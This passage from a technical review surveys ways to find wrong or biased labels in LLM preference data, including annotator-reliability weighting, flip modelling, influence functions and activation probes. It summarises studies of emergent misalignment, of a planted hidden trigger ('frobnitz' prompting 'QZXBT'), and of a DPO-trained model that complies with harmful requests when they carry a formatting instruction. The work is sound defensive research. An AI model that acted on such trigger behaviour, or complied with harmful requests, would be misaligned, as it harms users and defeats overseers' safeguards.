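Under RE-PO, unlike under the ordinary loss, a label's effect fades once the label contradicts the model strongly enough. Cao and colleagues write that a low w reverses the update, pushing the model toward the opposite preference. By their formulas, however, this happens only if the annotator's estimated reliability is below 0.5. Above 0.5, w is always larger than p, so even a very suspicious label still pushes the model slightly toward the preference it records.

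Recomputing w for the whole dataset after every update would be slow, so in practice RE-PO adjusts the reliabilities after each small batch:

ηₖ ← (1 − α)ηₖ + α × (average w of annotator k's labels in the batch)

In the main experiments, η starts at 0.9 and α is 0.1. If an annotator's labels in one batch have an average w of 0.5, the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.86. After ten batches that include the annotator, the starting value still makes up 35 percent of the estimate. Annotators with few labels therefore keep a reliability close to the starting value, regardless of how they labeled.

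### The perfectly calibrated model

Theorem 4.1 in the paper gives conditions under which the third step finds the annotator's true reliability. It assumes unlimited labels and a perfectly calibrated model, meaning that the model's probabilities match the true chances of each noise-free preference. It also assumes that these probabilities are not all exactly one half. Repeating the update then leads to the true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1.

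If the reliability estimate is already right, each w is the true probability that the label is correct, so the average w is the true reliability and the update changes nothing. The likelihood, as a function of η alone, has only one peak, so the updates can't converge to any other value.

The theorem avoids the sign problem from the three-annotator identity because a calibrated model already determines which direction is right. But a perfectly calibrated model is nearly as good as an answer key for estimating reliability, and the original problem was the lack of an answer key. The theorem doesn't show that the model and the reliabilities can be learned together from the same labels.

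Learning annotator reliability and the reward model together is harder partly because random errors affect the labels in the same way as a smaller reward margin between the two responses. Comparing annotators on similar response pairs shows who is more reliable, but a flexible enough model can fit the same labels with lower overall reliability and larger margins, or the reverse.

In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use a different model, which multiplies the margin by the annotator's competence. A competence of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, 0 gives random choices, and −1 gives systematically reversed ones. This model has a similar problem, because doubling every score and halving every competence leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so they fix the scale of the scores by convention.

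### When the model has the annotators' bias

As an extreme case that keeps the arithmetic easy, suppose the model has learned to prefer length. It gives the longer response a probability of 0.9 on every comparison, although the longer response is better only half the time. If an annotator chooses the longer response in a share q of comparisons, the best-fitting reliability is (q − 0.1) / 0.8.

| Annotator | Chooses the longer response | Correct labels | Estimated reliability |
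|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the better response | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Errs only toward length | 70% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Chooses by length, ignoring quality | 90% | 50% | 1.00 |

The estimates rank the annotators in reverse order of reliability. The perfect annotator's estimate is 0.50, so their labels have no effect on training. If the shorter response had been better in 60 percent of that annotator's comparisons, the estimate would be 0.375, and RE-PO would train the model toward the opposite of each correct label. The biased annotator's labels count in full, which reinforces the bias that produced the estimates.

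Real labels are less one-sided. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a rule favoring longer responses matches about 57 percent of the human labels in Arena and PRISM. Some of those longer responses were presumably better, so this figure isn't the rate of biased choices. It still suggests that a model can learn a preference for length from ordinary data, though a weaker bias in the model would distort the reliabilities less.

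Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) studied how such a process comes to favor one side in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. Their method learns rewards for simulated robots from several experts, each of whom labels different pairs of movements. Each expert has a trust value between −1 and 1, and a negative value reverses the expert's labels. In a test without robots, they tried all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and systematically reversed experts in a group of ten.

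When reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones and all scores started at zero, training found the right ranking about 99 percent of the time. When reversed experts were the majority, it found the opposite ranking and treated the reversed experts as reliable. The paper calls this "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee." When the scores started at large random values, training found the right ranking only about 57 percent of the time, even when most experts were reliable, because it tended to treat whichever experts happened to agree with the random scores as reliable.

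A shared length bias produces wrong labels only where length and quality conflict, so it isn't a complete reversal. But biased annotators can be the majority on those comparisons.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels, but say that they start from language models that already have good preferences and did not see this failure in their experiments. A good starting model offers less protection than it seems to in DPO, which scores a response by how much more probable it has become than under the reference model. The two models are normally identical at the start, so every margin is zero and every p is 0.5, however good the starting model is. The first updates therefore give all labels the same weight, much like the zero start in Hosseini and colleagues' test, and favor a bias that most annotators share. A good starting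 model may still generalize better from those labels.

Gold questions in which the shorter response is clearly better would expose the problem, because the annotators with the highest estimated reliability would tend to do worse on them.

### What the RE-PO experiments measured

Most of the published results evaluate the finished language model rather than the detection of bad labels. Cao and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judge compares the trained model's responses with reference responses. Its length-controlled win rate is how often the trained model wins, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. The largest gain in this rate was 7.0 points, for Mistral-7B trained with DPO.

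| Training data | Separate reliability for each annotator? | Model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on UltraFeedback | No | Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 35.5 |
| Based on UltraFeedback | No | Llama-3-8B | 40.8 | 44.1 |
| MultiPref | Yes | Mistral-7B | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| MultiPref | Yes | Llama-3-8B | 36.7 | 41.1 |

RE-PO also improved three other training algorithms on both models, raising raw and length-controlled win rates by 1.3 to 7.0 points. But the first two datasets, built on UltraFeedback prompts, don't identify annotators. The researchers treated all the labels as coming from one "virtual annotator", so there was a single η for the whole dataset and no individual annotator's reliability to estimate. In that form, RE-PO is a loss that gives less weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability.

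MultiPref identifies its 227 annotators, and RE-PO gave each one a separate reliability. The gains on MultiPref were 3.0 and 4.4 points, compared with 7.0 and 3.3 points with one virtual annotator. The datasets differ, so the comparison is not clean, but it provides no evidence that knowing who made each choice helps. Training on MultiPref with a single shared η would have tested this directly.

The 7-point gain also depends on the researchers' chosen settings, which scored best on this benchmark. With other starting values for η or other values of α, the same model scored between 30.1 and 33.4, still better than the 28.5 of ordinary DPO.

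Only one experiment checked estimated reliabilities against known ones. The researchers took GPT-4o's choices on UltraFeedback pairs as the truth, made copies of the dataset for one or two simulated annotators, and added increasing amounts of noise to the labels. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The estimates followed the true reliabilities closely, and when only the second annotator's labels got worse, only that annotator's estimate fell. This is good evidence that RE-PO can detect annotators who make random errors. The experiment didn't test a bias that annotators shared, the case where the calibration assumption matters most.

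MultiPref has no true reliabilities to compare the estimates with. Most estimates were close to 1, but some were much lower. Raising the starting value from 0.80 to 0.99 moved the high estimates closer to 1, while the group of low ones remained. Under Theorem 4.1 the starting value shouldn't matter, so the exact values of the high estimates deserve little trust. The low estimates are more informative, though they could belong to annotators with unusual tastes as well as careless ones.

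The paper also shows two labels to which RE-PO assigned a very low probability of being correct. For one of them, the probability was 0.037. The prompt asked for the category of a text as a number and nothing else, and both responses began with the correct number, 13. The rejected response then added a sentence of explanation, while the chosen one invented more texts and classified some of them incorrectly. The example is convincing, but two examples don't show how many low-probability labels are mistakes.

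### Errors that depend on the comparison

RE-PO gives an annotator the same error rate on every comparison. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the error rate depend on the comparison instead, and ignore who made the choice. Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), uses the same mixture, with a flip probability ε in place of 1 − η:

P(label) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), where ε = σ(ω · h + ω₀)

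Here h is a list of features of the comparison, and training learns the weights ω and ω₀. The list contains the average and the difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities under the language model, and implicit rewards. The researchers expect more errors when responses are long or hard to read. Training starts with a warm-up for the flip model, then alternates between the flip model and the language model.

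FA-DPO doesn't need annotator identities, so it can be applied to datasets such as HH. But it uses the absolute difference in length, so ε is the same whether the annotator chose the longer response or the shorter one. FA-DPO can therefore learn that labels are less trustworthy when the lengths differ greatly, but not that only choices of the longer response are suspect, which is the pattern that length bias produces.

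To test the method, Xu and colleagues flipped labels according to a rule. They gave every comparison a flip probability calculated from its features, reversed the labels whose probability was at least 0.8, and adjusted the rule to control the total share. They then measured how often the trained model ranked clean test comparisons correctly, and how often its responses beat those of the model before preference training. These are the results for Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback:

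| Labels flipped | DPO accuracy | FA-DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | FA-DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 73.1% | 67.0% | 66.9% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 69.8% | 56.4% | 66.9% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 69.8% |

FA-DPO does as well with 40 percent of the labels flipped as with 20 percent. The flips follow a rule, so a method that has learned the rule can reverse them and lose almost nothing, whereas random flips would give it no rule to learn. The predicted and actual flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.935, which is direct evidence that the method detects flips. But the flips depended strongly on length, and the researchers gave the flip model only length features, to create some mismatch with the rule. Human errors may depend on things that none of the features measure, such as whether a claim is hard to check.

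Only the first row involves errors that were originally in the data. In that row, accuracy rose by almost 5 points, but the win rate didn't improve.

FA-DPO's theory has the same gap as RE-PO's, in that it doesn't cover learning the preference model and the flip probabilities at the same time. One theorem shows that FA-DPO learns the same preferences as it would from clean data if the flip probabilities are correct. Another shows that gradient descent finds the right flip parameters if the preference model is accurate. If labels on long comparisons contradict what the model has learned from short ones, the labels may be errors, or people may want something different from long answers.

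*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison its own reliability. This makes the model flexible enough to fit any set of labels, so the method assumes that most comparisons are reliable and penalizes exceptions. A bias that affects most comparisons would violate this assumption.

### Going back to several labels

If a dataset has several labels per comparison, an auditor can estimate reliability before training, without using the model's predictions. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this with Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). RGPO fits a Dawid-Skene model with three possible labels (A, B and tie), drops the comparisons classified as ties, and weights the rest by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. With the paper's scaling, a unanimous vote has a weight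 of 0.88, and a three-to-one vote among equally reliable annotators has a weight of 0.59.

On MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO from 35.6 to 38.3. The latent-class labels alone gave 37.5 and the weights alone gave 35.8, so most of the gain came from the latent-class step. That step also increased the share of comparisons classified as ties from 12 to 29 percent, so part of the benefit may come from leaving out comparisons that divided annotators. Removing the comparisons in which annotators reported the least confidence gave only 36.1. Results varied across other algorithms and models, from a 7-point gain for one to small losses on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard.

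RGPO and RE-PO disagree about the reliability of the same 227 annotators. RE-PO's estimates were close to 1 for most of them, while RGPO's averaged 0.646. The two methods define reliability differently. RGPO averages an annotator's accuracy over the three labels, so someone who picks a winner where the model infers a tie counts as wrong. RE-PO has no ties and can treat the same disagreement as a close call between two responses with similar scores. RGPO also used only the judgments of helpfulness. Readers therefore need to know which model produced a reliability of 0.65 before they can interpret it as a 35 percent error rate.

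Huang and colleagues found that some of RGPO's lowest reliability scores came from annotators with very few labels. A company that dismissed everyone below 0.4 would mostly dismiss people it knew little about. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify annotators, so the researchers treated each label's position in the record as if it were a person. The six positions had reliabilities between 0.479 and 0.699, but these figures don't measure the reliability of any individual.

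### What the annotator could have known

None of these methods can correct a mistake that nearly all annotators make and the model learns. To do that, an auditor needs information from outside the labels, such as which questions annotators can judge. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences, given gaps in knowledge, limited time and cognitive biases. (Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people can't fully judge.) In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

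A simplified version shows why this can work. Let accuracy add f points to a response's score and polish add s points. Annotators compare a polished false response with a plain true one. On easy questions, they choose the false response 27 percent of the time, so s − f = −1. On hard questions, they choose it 73 percent of the time. A model that pools the two kinds of question and assumes annotators know equally much about both gives polish and accuracy equal weight. If the auditor knows that accuracy has only a fifth of its usual influence on hard questions, because annotators mostly can't check the facts, then s − 0.2f = 1. Together, the two equations give f = 2.5 and s = 1.5, so the true response gets the higher score on hard questions too, even though most annotators rejected it.

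The auditor supplied the one-fifth figure in this example, and the labels can't confirm it. If annotators recognized the error on hard questions and still preferred the polished response, the same correction would overrule a real preference. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* gives a more general treatment. It models what evaluators believe about an AI system's behavior to interpret their feedback, and analyzes when their values remain ambiguous even with such a model. To reduce the need for an exact model of those beliefs, it proposes using a broader model that covers many possible beliefs, perhaps built from the internal representations of an existing AI model.

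## How does gradient-based attribution find bad comparisons?

Gradient-based attribution uses a separate validation set of comparisons with trusted labels. The auditor measures how well the reward model predicts these labels, then estimates how much giving each training comparison slightly more weight in training would have improved or worsened the predictions. The comparisons that would have worsened them most go to the top of a list for review.

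The direct way to measure a comparison's effect is to retrain the reward model without it and measure the difference. Doing this for every comparison in HH would mean training more than 169,000 reward models. An influence function estimates all these effects from a single trained model. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to study how single observations affect a fitted model, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

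### The influence of one comparison

Suppose training has found the parameters that minimize the average loss over all n comparisons. At that minimum the gradient, which is the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each parameter, is zero. Now give comparison i a small extra weight ε. Its own gradient, gᵢ, moves the parameters away from the old minimum until the slopes of the other comparisons balance it:

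HΔθ + εgᵢ = 0, so Δθ = −εH⁻¹gᵢ

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters, and H is the Hessian, a square table of how quickly each slope changes as each parameter moves. If g_val is the gradient of the validation loss, the validation loss changes by about g_val · Δθ. Dividing by ε gives the influence:

Influence of comparison i = −g_val · H⁻¹gᵢ

A positive influence means more weight on the comparison would raise the validation loss, so the comparison is harmful. Leaving it out removes a weight of 1/n, which should lower the validation loss by about the influence divided by n.

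The training gradient gᵢ shows which way and how strongly the comparison moves the parameters. Its size is proportional to σ(−margin), the slope of the loss. Labels that contradict the reward model therefore tend to have large influence, unless the model has memorized them. If training has pushed a wrong label's margin up to 4, the factor is 0.02, and the comparison seems almost harmless.

The same factor applies to the validation gradient, so validation comparisons that the reward model gets wrong count most, and those it ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly count. The scores therefore depend on the reward model's current mistakes on one validation set, and a different set can give different scores.

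The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. If many other comparisons depend on a parameter, the loss curves steeply along it, so one more label can barely change that parameter.

### An example with two features

For example, a reward model might score responses on quality, with a weight of 1, and length, with a weight of 0.5. In the only validation comparison, the chosen response is 1 point better and 1 point shorter than the rejected one, a difference of (1, −1), so the margin is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In a training comparison, an annotator chose a response that was 1 point worse and 2 points longer, a difference of (−1, 2), so the margin is −1 + 1 = 0.

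In a linear model like this one, the gradient of a comparison's loss is −σ(−margin) times the difference in features:

- Training gradient: −0.5 × (−1, 2) = (0.5, −1)
- Validation gradient: −0.378 × (1, −1) = (−0.378, 0.378)

The simplest choice for the Hessian is the identity matrix, which treats all parameters as equally easy to move. The influence is then −(−0.378 × 0.5 + 0.378 × (−1)) = +0.57, so the comparison is harmful. Counting it more heavily in training would lower the reward model's weight on quality and raise its weight on length, and both changes would make the model worse at predicting the validation comparison.

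The identity matrix is a poor choice here, however. Suppose the training comparisons typically differ by 1 point in quality and 2 points in length. The loss then curves about four times as steeply along the length weight, so a single label can move that weight only a quarter as far. The table compares the two choices for four possible labels:

| The annotator chose a response that was | Label | Influence, identity Hessian | Influence, length curvature four times as large |
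|---|---|---|---|
| Worse and longer (−1, 2) | Wrong | +0.57 | +0.28 |
| Better and longer (1, 2) | Right | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Better and shorter (1, −2) | Right | −0.57 | −0.28 |
| Worse and shorter (−1, −2) | Wrong | −0.33 | +0.17 |

With the identity matrix, two of the four signs are misleading. A correct choice of a longer response seems slightly harmful, and a wrong choice of a shorter one seems helpful, because the validation comparison favors the shorter response and the identity matrix doesn't offset the large differences in length. The better Hessian corrects both signs, but it can't make up for a badly chosen validation set. If the chosen response in the validation comparison had been 1 point better and 5 points shorter, both signs would be misleading again.

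Some auditors skip the validation set and measure self-influence, which is how much a comparison's own loss would fall if that comparison were given more weight. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that mislabeled examples often have high self-influence because the model has to adjust to fit them, and illustrates this with images of handwritten digits. In the two-feature example, with the identity Hessian, self-influence is the squared length of the training gradient. It equals 1.25 both for choosing the worse, longer response and for the reverse choice of the better, shorter one. Self-influence can show that a label is unusual, but if most annotators share a bias, the unusual labels may be the correct ones.

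### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, so nobody can compute it in full for a language model. The usual first step is to consider only the parameters that training changed. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained model and trains a small set of added matrices. Min and colleagues trained about 42 million LoRA parameters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Hessian for the LoRA parameters alone would still have about 1.8 quadrillion entries and take up 7 petabytes.

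DataInf, the approximation they used, never builds this table. It replaces the Hessian with the average, over all training comparisons, of each gradient v multiplied by itself, plus a small constant λ that keeps the inverse from becoming too large. It then inverts each comparison's matrix separately and averages the inverses, because the inverse for a single gradient has a simple form:

(vvᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)(I − vvᵀ / (λ + vᵀv))

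With this formula, the calculation needs only dot products between gradients. But an average of inverses generally differs from the inverse of an average, and the known bound on the error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) notes that DataInf is therefore better suited to LoRA. Li and colleagues had trained all the parameters of their models, so they converted the models to a LoRA form before using DataInf.

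Storing the gradients for 100,000 comparisons would also take almost 16 terabytes, at 160 megabytes each. To compress each gradient, Min and colleagues shuffled its entries, multiplied each entry by a random +1 or −1, and summed the entries within each of 65,536 bins. They used the same shuffle and signs for every gradient. In the dot product of two compressed gradients, matching entries contribute their original products, while the products of mismatched entries have random signs and mostly cancel. The dot product therefore stays nearly the same, and storage falls to about 24 gigabytes.

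Compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours for 100,000 comparisons, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours and detected biased labels about equally well. To try a new validation set, an auditor who has stored the compressed gradients only has to compute the new validation gradients.

The conjugate gradient method solves the equation (H + λI)x = g_val by repeatedly improving a guess for x. Each step needs only the product of the Hessian with one vector, which software can compute without building the Hessian. The influence of each training comparison is then −x · gᵢ. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, applied this method to 1.2 million LoRA parameters. To save computation, they estimated the Hessian from a fresh sample of 20 training comparisons at every step. This adds noise because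 the method assumes that the Hessian stays the same.

Using the identity matrix, as in the first calculation above, takes the least compute. Researchers call this gradient similarity because it only compares the directions and sizes of two gradients.

The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, as a function of the margin, but generally not as a function of the neural network's parameters, because the margin depends on them nonlinearly. Li and colleagues argue that DataInf is theoretically sound for reward models because the loss is convex, but their argument requires convexity in the parameters. The case for influence functions in reward modeling therefore depends on experiments.

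### Finding planted bias

The most detailed experiments come from Min and colleagues, who corrupted known labels in two sets of 15,000 comparisons from HH. To imitate length bias, they made every label in a fifth of the first set favor the longer response, which reversed 6.56 percent of the set's labels. To imitate sycophancy bias in the second set, they had two language models rate each response from 1 to 5 for flattery and agreement with the user. They then reversed labels where the chosen response was slightly less sycophantic than the rejected one, which changed 4.17 percent of the set's labels.

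They then trained a reward model on each corrupted set and computed influence scores against a validation set selected to oppose the bias. For length, this was the Concise set, 2,629 comparisons in which annotators chose the shorter response. For sycophancy, it was 171 comparisons in which annotators chose the less sycophantic response. The table shows how well each method ranked the reversed labels above the others, measured by AUC (also called AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5).

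| Method | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low probability of the label under the reward model | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty (entropy) | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the validation set (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the nearest validation comparisons | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The two distance methods compare the reward model's internal activations on training and validation comparisons. The researchers also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro which response was more helpful. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions found more of the reversed labels than either model did, beating GPT-4o by 5.3 points for length and 14.8 points for sycophancy.

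Even with an AUC of 0.8, an auditor still has a lot to read. At the threshold that caught 80 percent of the labels reversed for length, the method also flagged 34 percent of the others. In a set of 15,000, the auditor would have to read about 5,500 flagged comparisons to find about 790 reversed labels. For sycophancy, the auditor would have to read about 7,800 to find about 500. Some of the apparent false alarms are probably errors that were already in HH, which would make the true precision higher, but nobody knows by how much.

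The length experiment omits a simpler baseline. Every reversed label favors the longer response, so an auditor could flag all comparisons in which the longer response won. Annotators chose the longer response in 57 percent of the validation comparisons. If the training data were similar, this rule would have an AUC of about 0.7, better than all the baselines in the table. Influence functions did better than this rule, so their scores reflect more than whether the longer response won, but their advantage over it is smaller than their advantage over the baselines in the table.

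### The choice of validation set

When Min and colleagues replaced the Concise set with its counterpart, in which annotators had chosen the longer response, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202. The reversed labels now scored among the most helpful in the data. Both validation sets came from the same annotators, and the researchers selected the labels only by length. Using both sets together gave an AUC above chance but below that of the Concise set alone.

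If a company drew its validation set at random from its own labels, the set would contain any bias that all its annotators shared, and the labels that expressed the bias would seem helpful. An auditor therefore has to suspect a particular bias and build a validation set that opposes it, much as a latent-class model detects length bias only after recoding by length.

The validation set can be small, since the AUC stopped improving at about 50 comparisons for length and 100 for sycophancy, few enough for experts to label carefully. But the comparisons have to resemble the training data. With 145 concise comparisons from HelpSteer2, which has more varied prompts and responses from a newer model, the AUC for length bias on HH was only 0.620, about the same as from ranking labels by the reward model's confidence.

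### Checking real labels

Min and colleagues also applied the method to HH's original labels. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the 100 comparisons the method ranked as most harmful and 100 random ones, without seeing the original labels.

| Comparisons judged | Original label wrong | Original label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful, Concise set | 47 | 38 | 15 |
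| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 most harmful, less sycophantic set | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

In one flagged comparison, a user locked out of a car asked whom to call. The chosen response recommended an app for jump-starts, and the rejected one suggested the manufacturer's roadside assistance number.

"Wrong" in this table means that the new annotators preferred the other response, so some of these cases may be differences of taste. The random comparisons are also a weak control, because most comparisons flagged with the Concise set presumably have a long chosen response, and the new annotators may have liked long responses less than the original annotators did. A sample of 100 random comparisons with equally long chosen responses would have shown how much the influence scores add beyond length. Even so, 47 against 13 is a large difference, and the list would save a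 reviewer time.

Reversing the labels automatically would be risky, because 38 of the first 100 were correct and reversing a correct label does more damage than removing the comparison. In the two-feature model, removing a comparison takes away a gradient of size σ(−margin) times the feature difference, while reversing its label changes the gradient by the full feature difference. Reversal therefore has about eight times the effect of removal for a correct label with a margin of 2, but only 1.14 times the effect for a wrong label with a margin of −2.

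The researchers nevertheless tried reversing labels automatically in the corrupted data. Reversing the 9.84 percent of labels with the highest scores raised the reward model's accuracy on the Concise set from 49.9 to 64.1 percent, but lowered it from 44.9 to 38.1 percent on the set where the longer response won. Accuracy across both sets, weighted by size, rose from 47 to 49 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the reward model trained on uncorrupted labels reached 49. The reversals made the reward model favor shorter responses, but these figures don't show that it became better at recognizing good ones.

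The sycophancy result is more encouraging. Accuracy on the two validation sets combined rose from 64 to 70 percent, above the 68 percent for uncorrupted labels. But the researchers measured part of this accuracy on the same 171 comparisons they had used to choose which labels to reverse, so some improvement was to be expected.

### Teaching an annotator to label like an expert

Influence scores might also help annotators improve. Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, who had time to label only 432 comparisons, and a non-expert, Bob, who labeled 8,218. Both relied on HelpSteer2's human ratings of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted them differently. Alice's weight for verbosity was −0.33, while all five versions of Bob had a positive one. Bob agreed with Alice on about 73 percent of comparisons.

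The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels, used Alice's as the validation set, and split Bob's comparisons at the median influence into a helpful half and a harmful half. They then fitted a linear classifier to separate the halves by ratings and used its weights as Bob's new strategy. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 points, and 50 of Alice's labels were enough for most of the improvement. The reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 points. Splitting the comparisons by distance from the validation set instead of influence made Bob worse.

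The experiment simulated its annotators and assumed that Alice and Bob would rate each quality identically and disagree only about its importance. A real non-expert may fail to notice that a response is incorrect, and changing the weights can't fix that. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and suggest testing it with people.

### Removing the most harmful comparisons

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tested whether removing harmful comparisons improves a reward model when no errors have been planted in the labels. They used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries from TL;DR, a public dataset. They computed influence against 100 random validation comparisons, removed the most harmful training comparisons, and retrained the model.

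The best result was a 1.5 percent gain in accuracy after removing 10 percent of the comparisons. The researchers report that it was not statistically significant; the test set had 1,000 comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. They had also deleted the texts that the summaries described, to save computation. If an annotator had preferred a dull but accurate summary to a lively false one, the reward model's input lacked the text that would explain the preference, so a correct label could easily seem harmful.

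Gradient similarity was no better than random removal at finding harmful comparisons, but better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30 percent it ranked most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the influence function's top 30 percent left it at about 56 percent. The researchers speculate that the loss curves more steeply around harmful comparisons, so the Hessian matters more for them. This would fit the two-feature example, where the identity matrix gave the wrong sign to one of the two wrong labels. But the two methods largely agreed on which comparisons were worst. If both removed mostly the same comparisons, the difference between their results may be mostly noise.

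### Influence on behavior and wrong labels

Retraining is the strongest test of influence scores, but it takes a lot of compute and results vary from run to run. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) retrained 12 models for each set of examples they removed. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad advice starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They used influence scores to predict which training examples made those answers more harmful. Their training data were examples of bad advice rather than comparisons.

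A model trained on 5,900 examples of bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45 percent of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. When the data was split into tenths by influence score, models trained on higher-scoring tenths were generally more misaligned. Gradient similarity worked nearly as well as EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer and takes more compute.

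All 5,900 examples were bad advice, so the influence scores measured something other than whether an example was wrong. In another test, half the advice was good. WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for EK-FAC influence scores. But removing data by EK-FAC score changed the model's behavior at least as much as removing it by WildGuard score. An auditor may therefore need one ranking to count wrong labels and another to change the model's behavior.

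Influence also depends on the model. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for automotive advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Scores from another model also usually worked less well for filtering than the model's own scores. A company that computes influence scores with a small reward model can't assume that they apply to a larger one.

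### Could gradient size explain the results?

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution during reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own responses. Nautiyal gave a small language model a hidden habit of answering prompts that contained "frobnitz" with the made-up word "QZXBT". A short round of supervised training introduced the habit, and a bonus reward for certain responses early in reinforcement learning strengthened it. The responses that received the bonus were the correct answers for attribution to find.

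Three attribution methods found bonus responses about as well as ranking by the size of the gradient alone, without any reference to the habit. When the methods picked as many responses as there were bonus responses, about 40 percent of their picks were right, compared with 42, 40 and 39 percent for gradient size in three training runs and 9 percent for random picks. The bonus had created differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, and the training algorithm makes updates only when there are such differences. The methods had therefore mostly found the steps that updated the model, and among those steps every method was close to chance.

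Nautiyal then computed gradients for individual responses and corrected for fluency, because the model's more probable responses also tended to contain the planted word. Over five batches of responses from three trained models, the AUC for gradient direction ranged from 0.45 to 0.63. For one of those models, it was 0.62 on the first batch and 0.53 on the second, so the conclusion could depend on which batch was used. However, the gradient of the planted word itself pointed in the expected direction in all three runs when the target came from real responses. The many other words in a full response probably obscure this signal.

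That failure involved one planted word in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it may not carry over to reward models, which learn from fixed comparisons. But the control takes little compute and applies equally well to reward models. The size of a comparison's gradient depends on how strongly the label contradicts the reward model and how much the two responses differ. Min and colleagues' confidence baseline measures the contradiction, and its AUC for length bias was 0.62, against 0.80 for influence. Contradiction alone therefore doesn't explain their result, but they did not test gradient size as a whole.

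### Using activations instead of gradients

A probe is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to some behavior. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* uses one to search preference data for the cause of a real fault in OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. After DPO training, the model complied with harmful requests it had previously refused, as long as they included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

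The researchers collected 150 prompts on which the model's behavior had changed. For each prompt, they subtracted the average activations for the old response from those for the new one, then averaged these differences across prompts to get a probe. For each training comparison, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen one, and ranked comparisons by how closely the direction of this difference matched the probe's. In the top-ranked comparisons, the chosen response complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused.

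Removing the probe's top 30,000 of 378,000 comparisons and retraining reduced harmful responses by 63 percent, more than a gradient-based method or a language model judge achieved. Scoring all the data cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The gradient method and the judge did better than the probe when only a small number of comparisons were removed. Reversing the labels of the top 30,000 comparisons reduced harmful responses by 78 percent but slightly reduced mathematical ability.

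Goodfire takes the success of reversal as evidence that the data contain systematically mislabeled pairs. Some pairs clearly seem to be mislabeled, but one of the five highest-ranked prompts was a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and a developer could reasonably want the model to write it. Language models generated this dataset, so the result is not direct evidence about human annotators either.

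Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the validation examples in the influence calculation with a direction, such as a probe, so that the score estimates a training example's effect on a concept. They show that simple probe methods are first-order approximations of this score and run more than ten times as fast. In one of their tests, which used the chatbot conversations in the Open Assistant dataset, a model trained on only the 5 percent that a simple probe method ranked as safest was as capable as a model trained on the whole dataset and produced substantially fewer harmful outputs.

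A probe needs examples of the behavior rather than trusted labels, so the auditor still has to know what to look for. Li and colleagues similarly built validation pairs from a model's responses before and after training, and used influence functions to trace changes such as a growing tendency to agree with stereotypes. They checked selected comparisons by reading them and did not retrain the model.

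### When the cause is spread across the data

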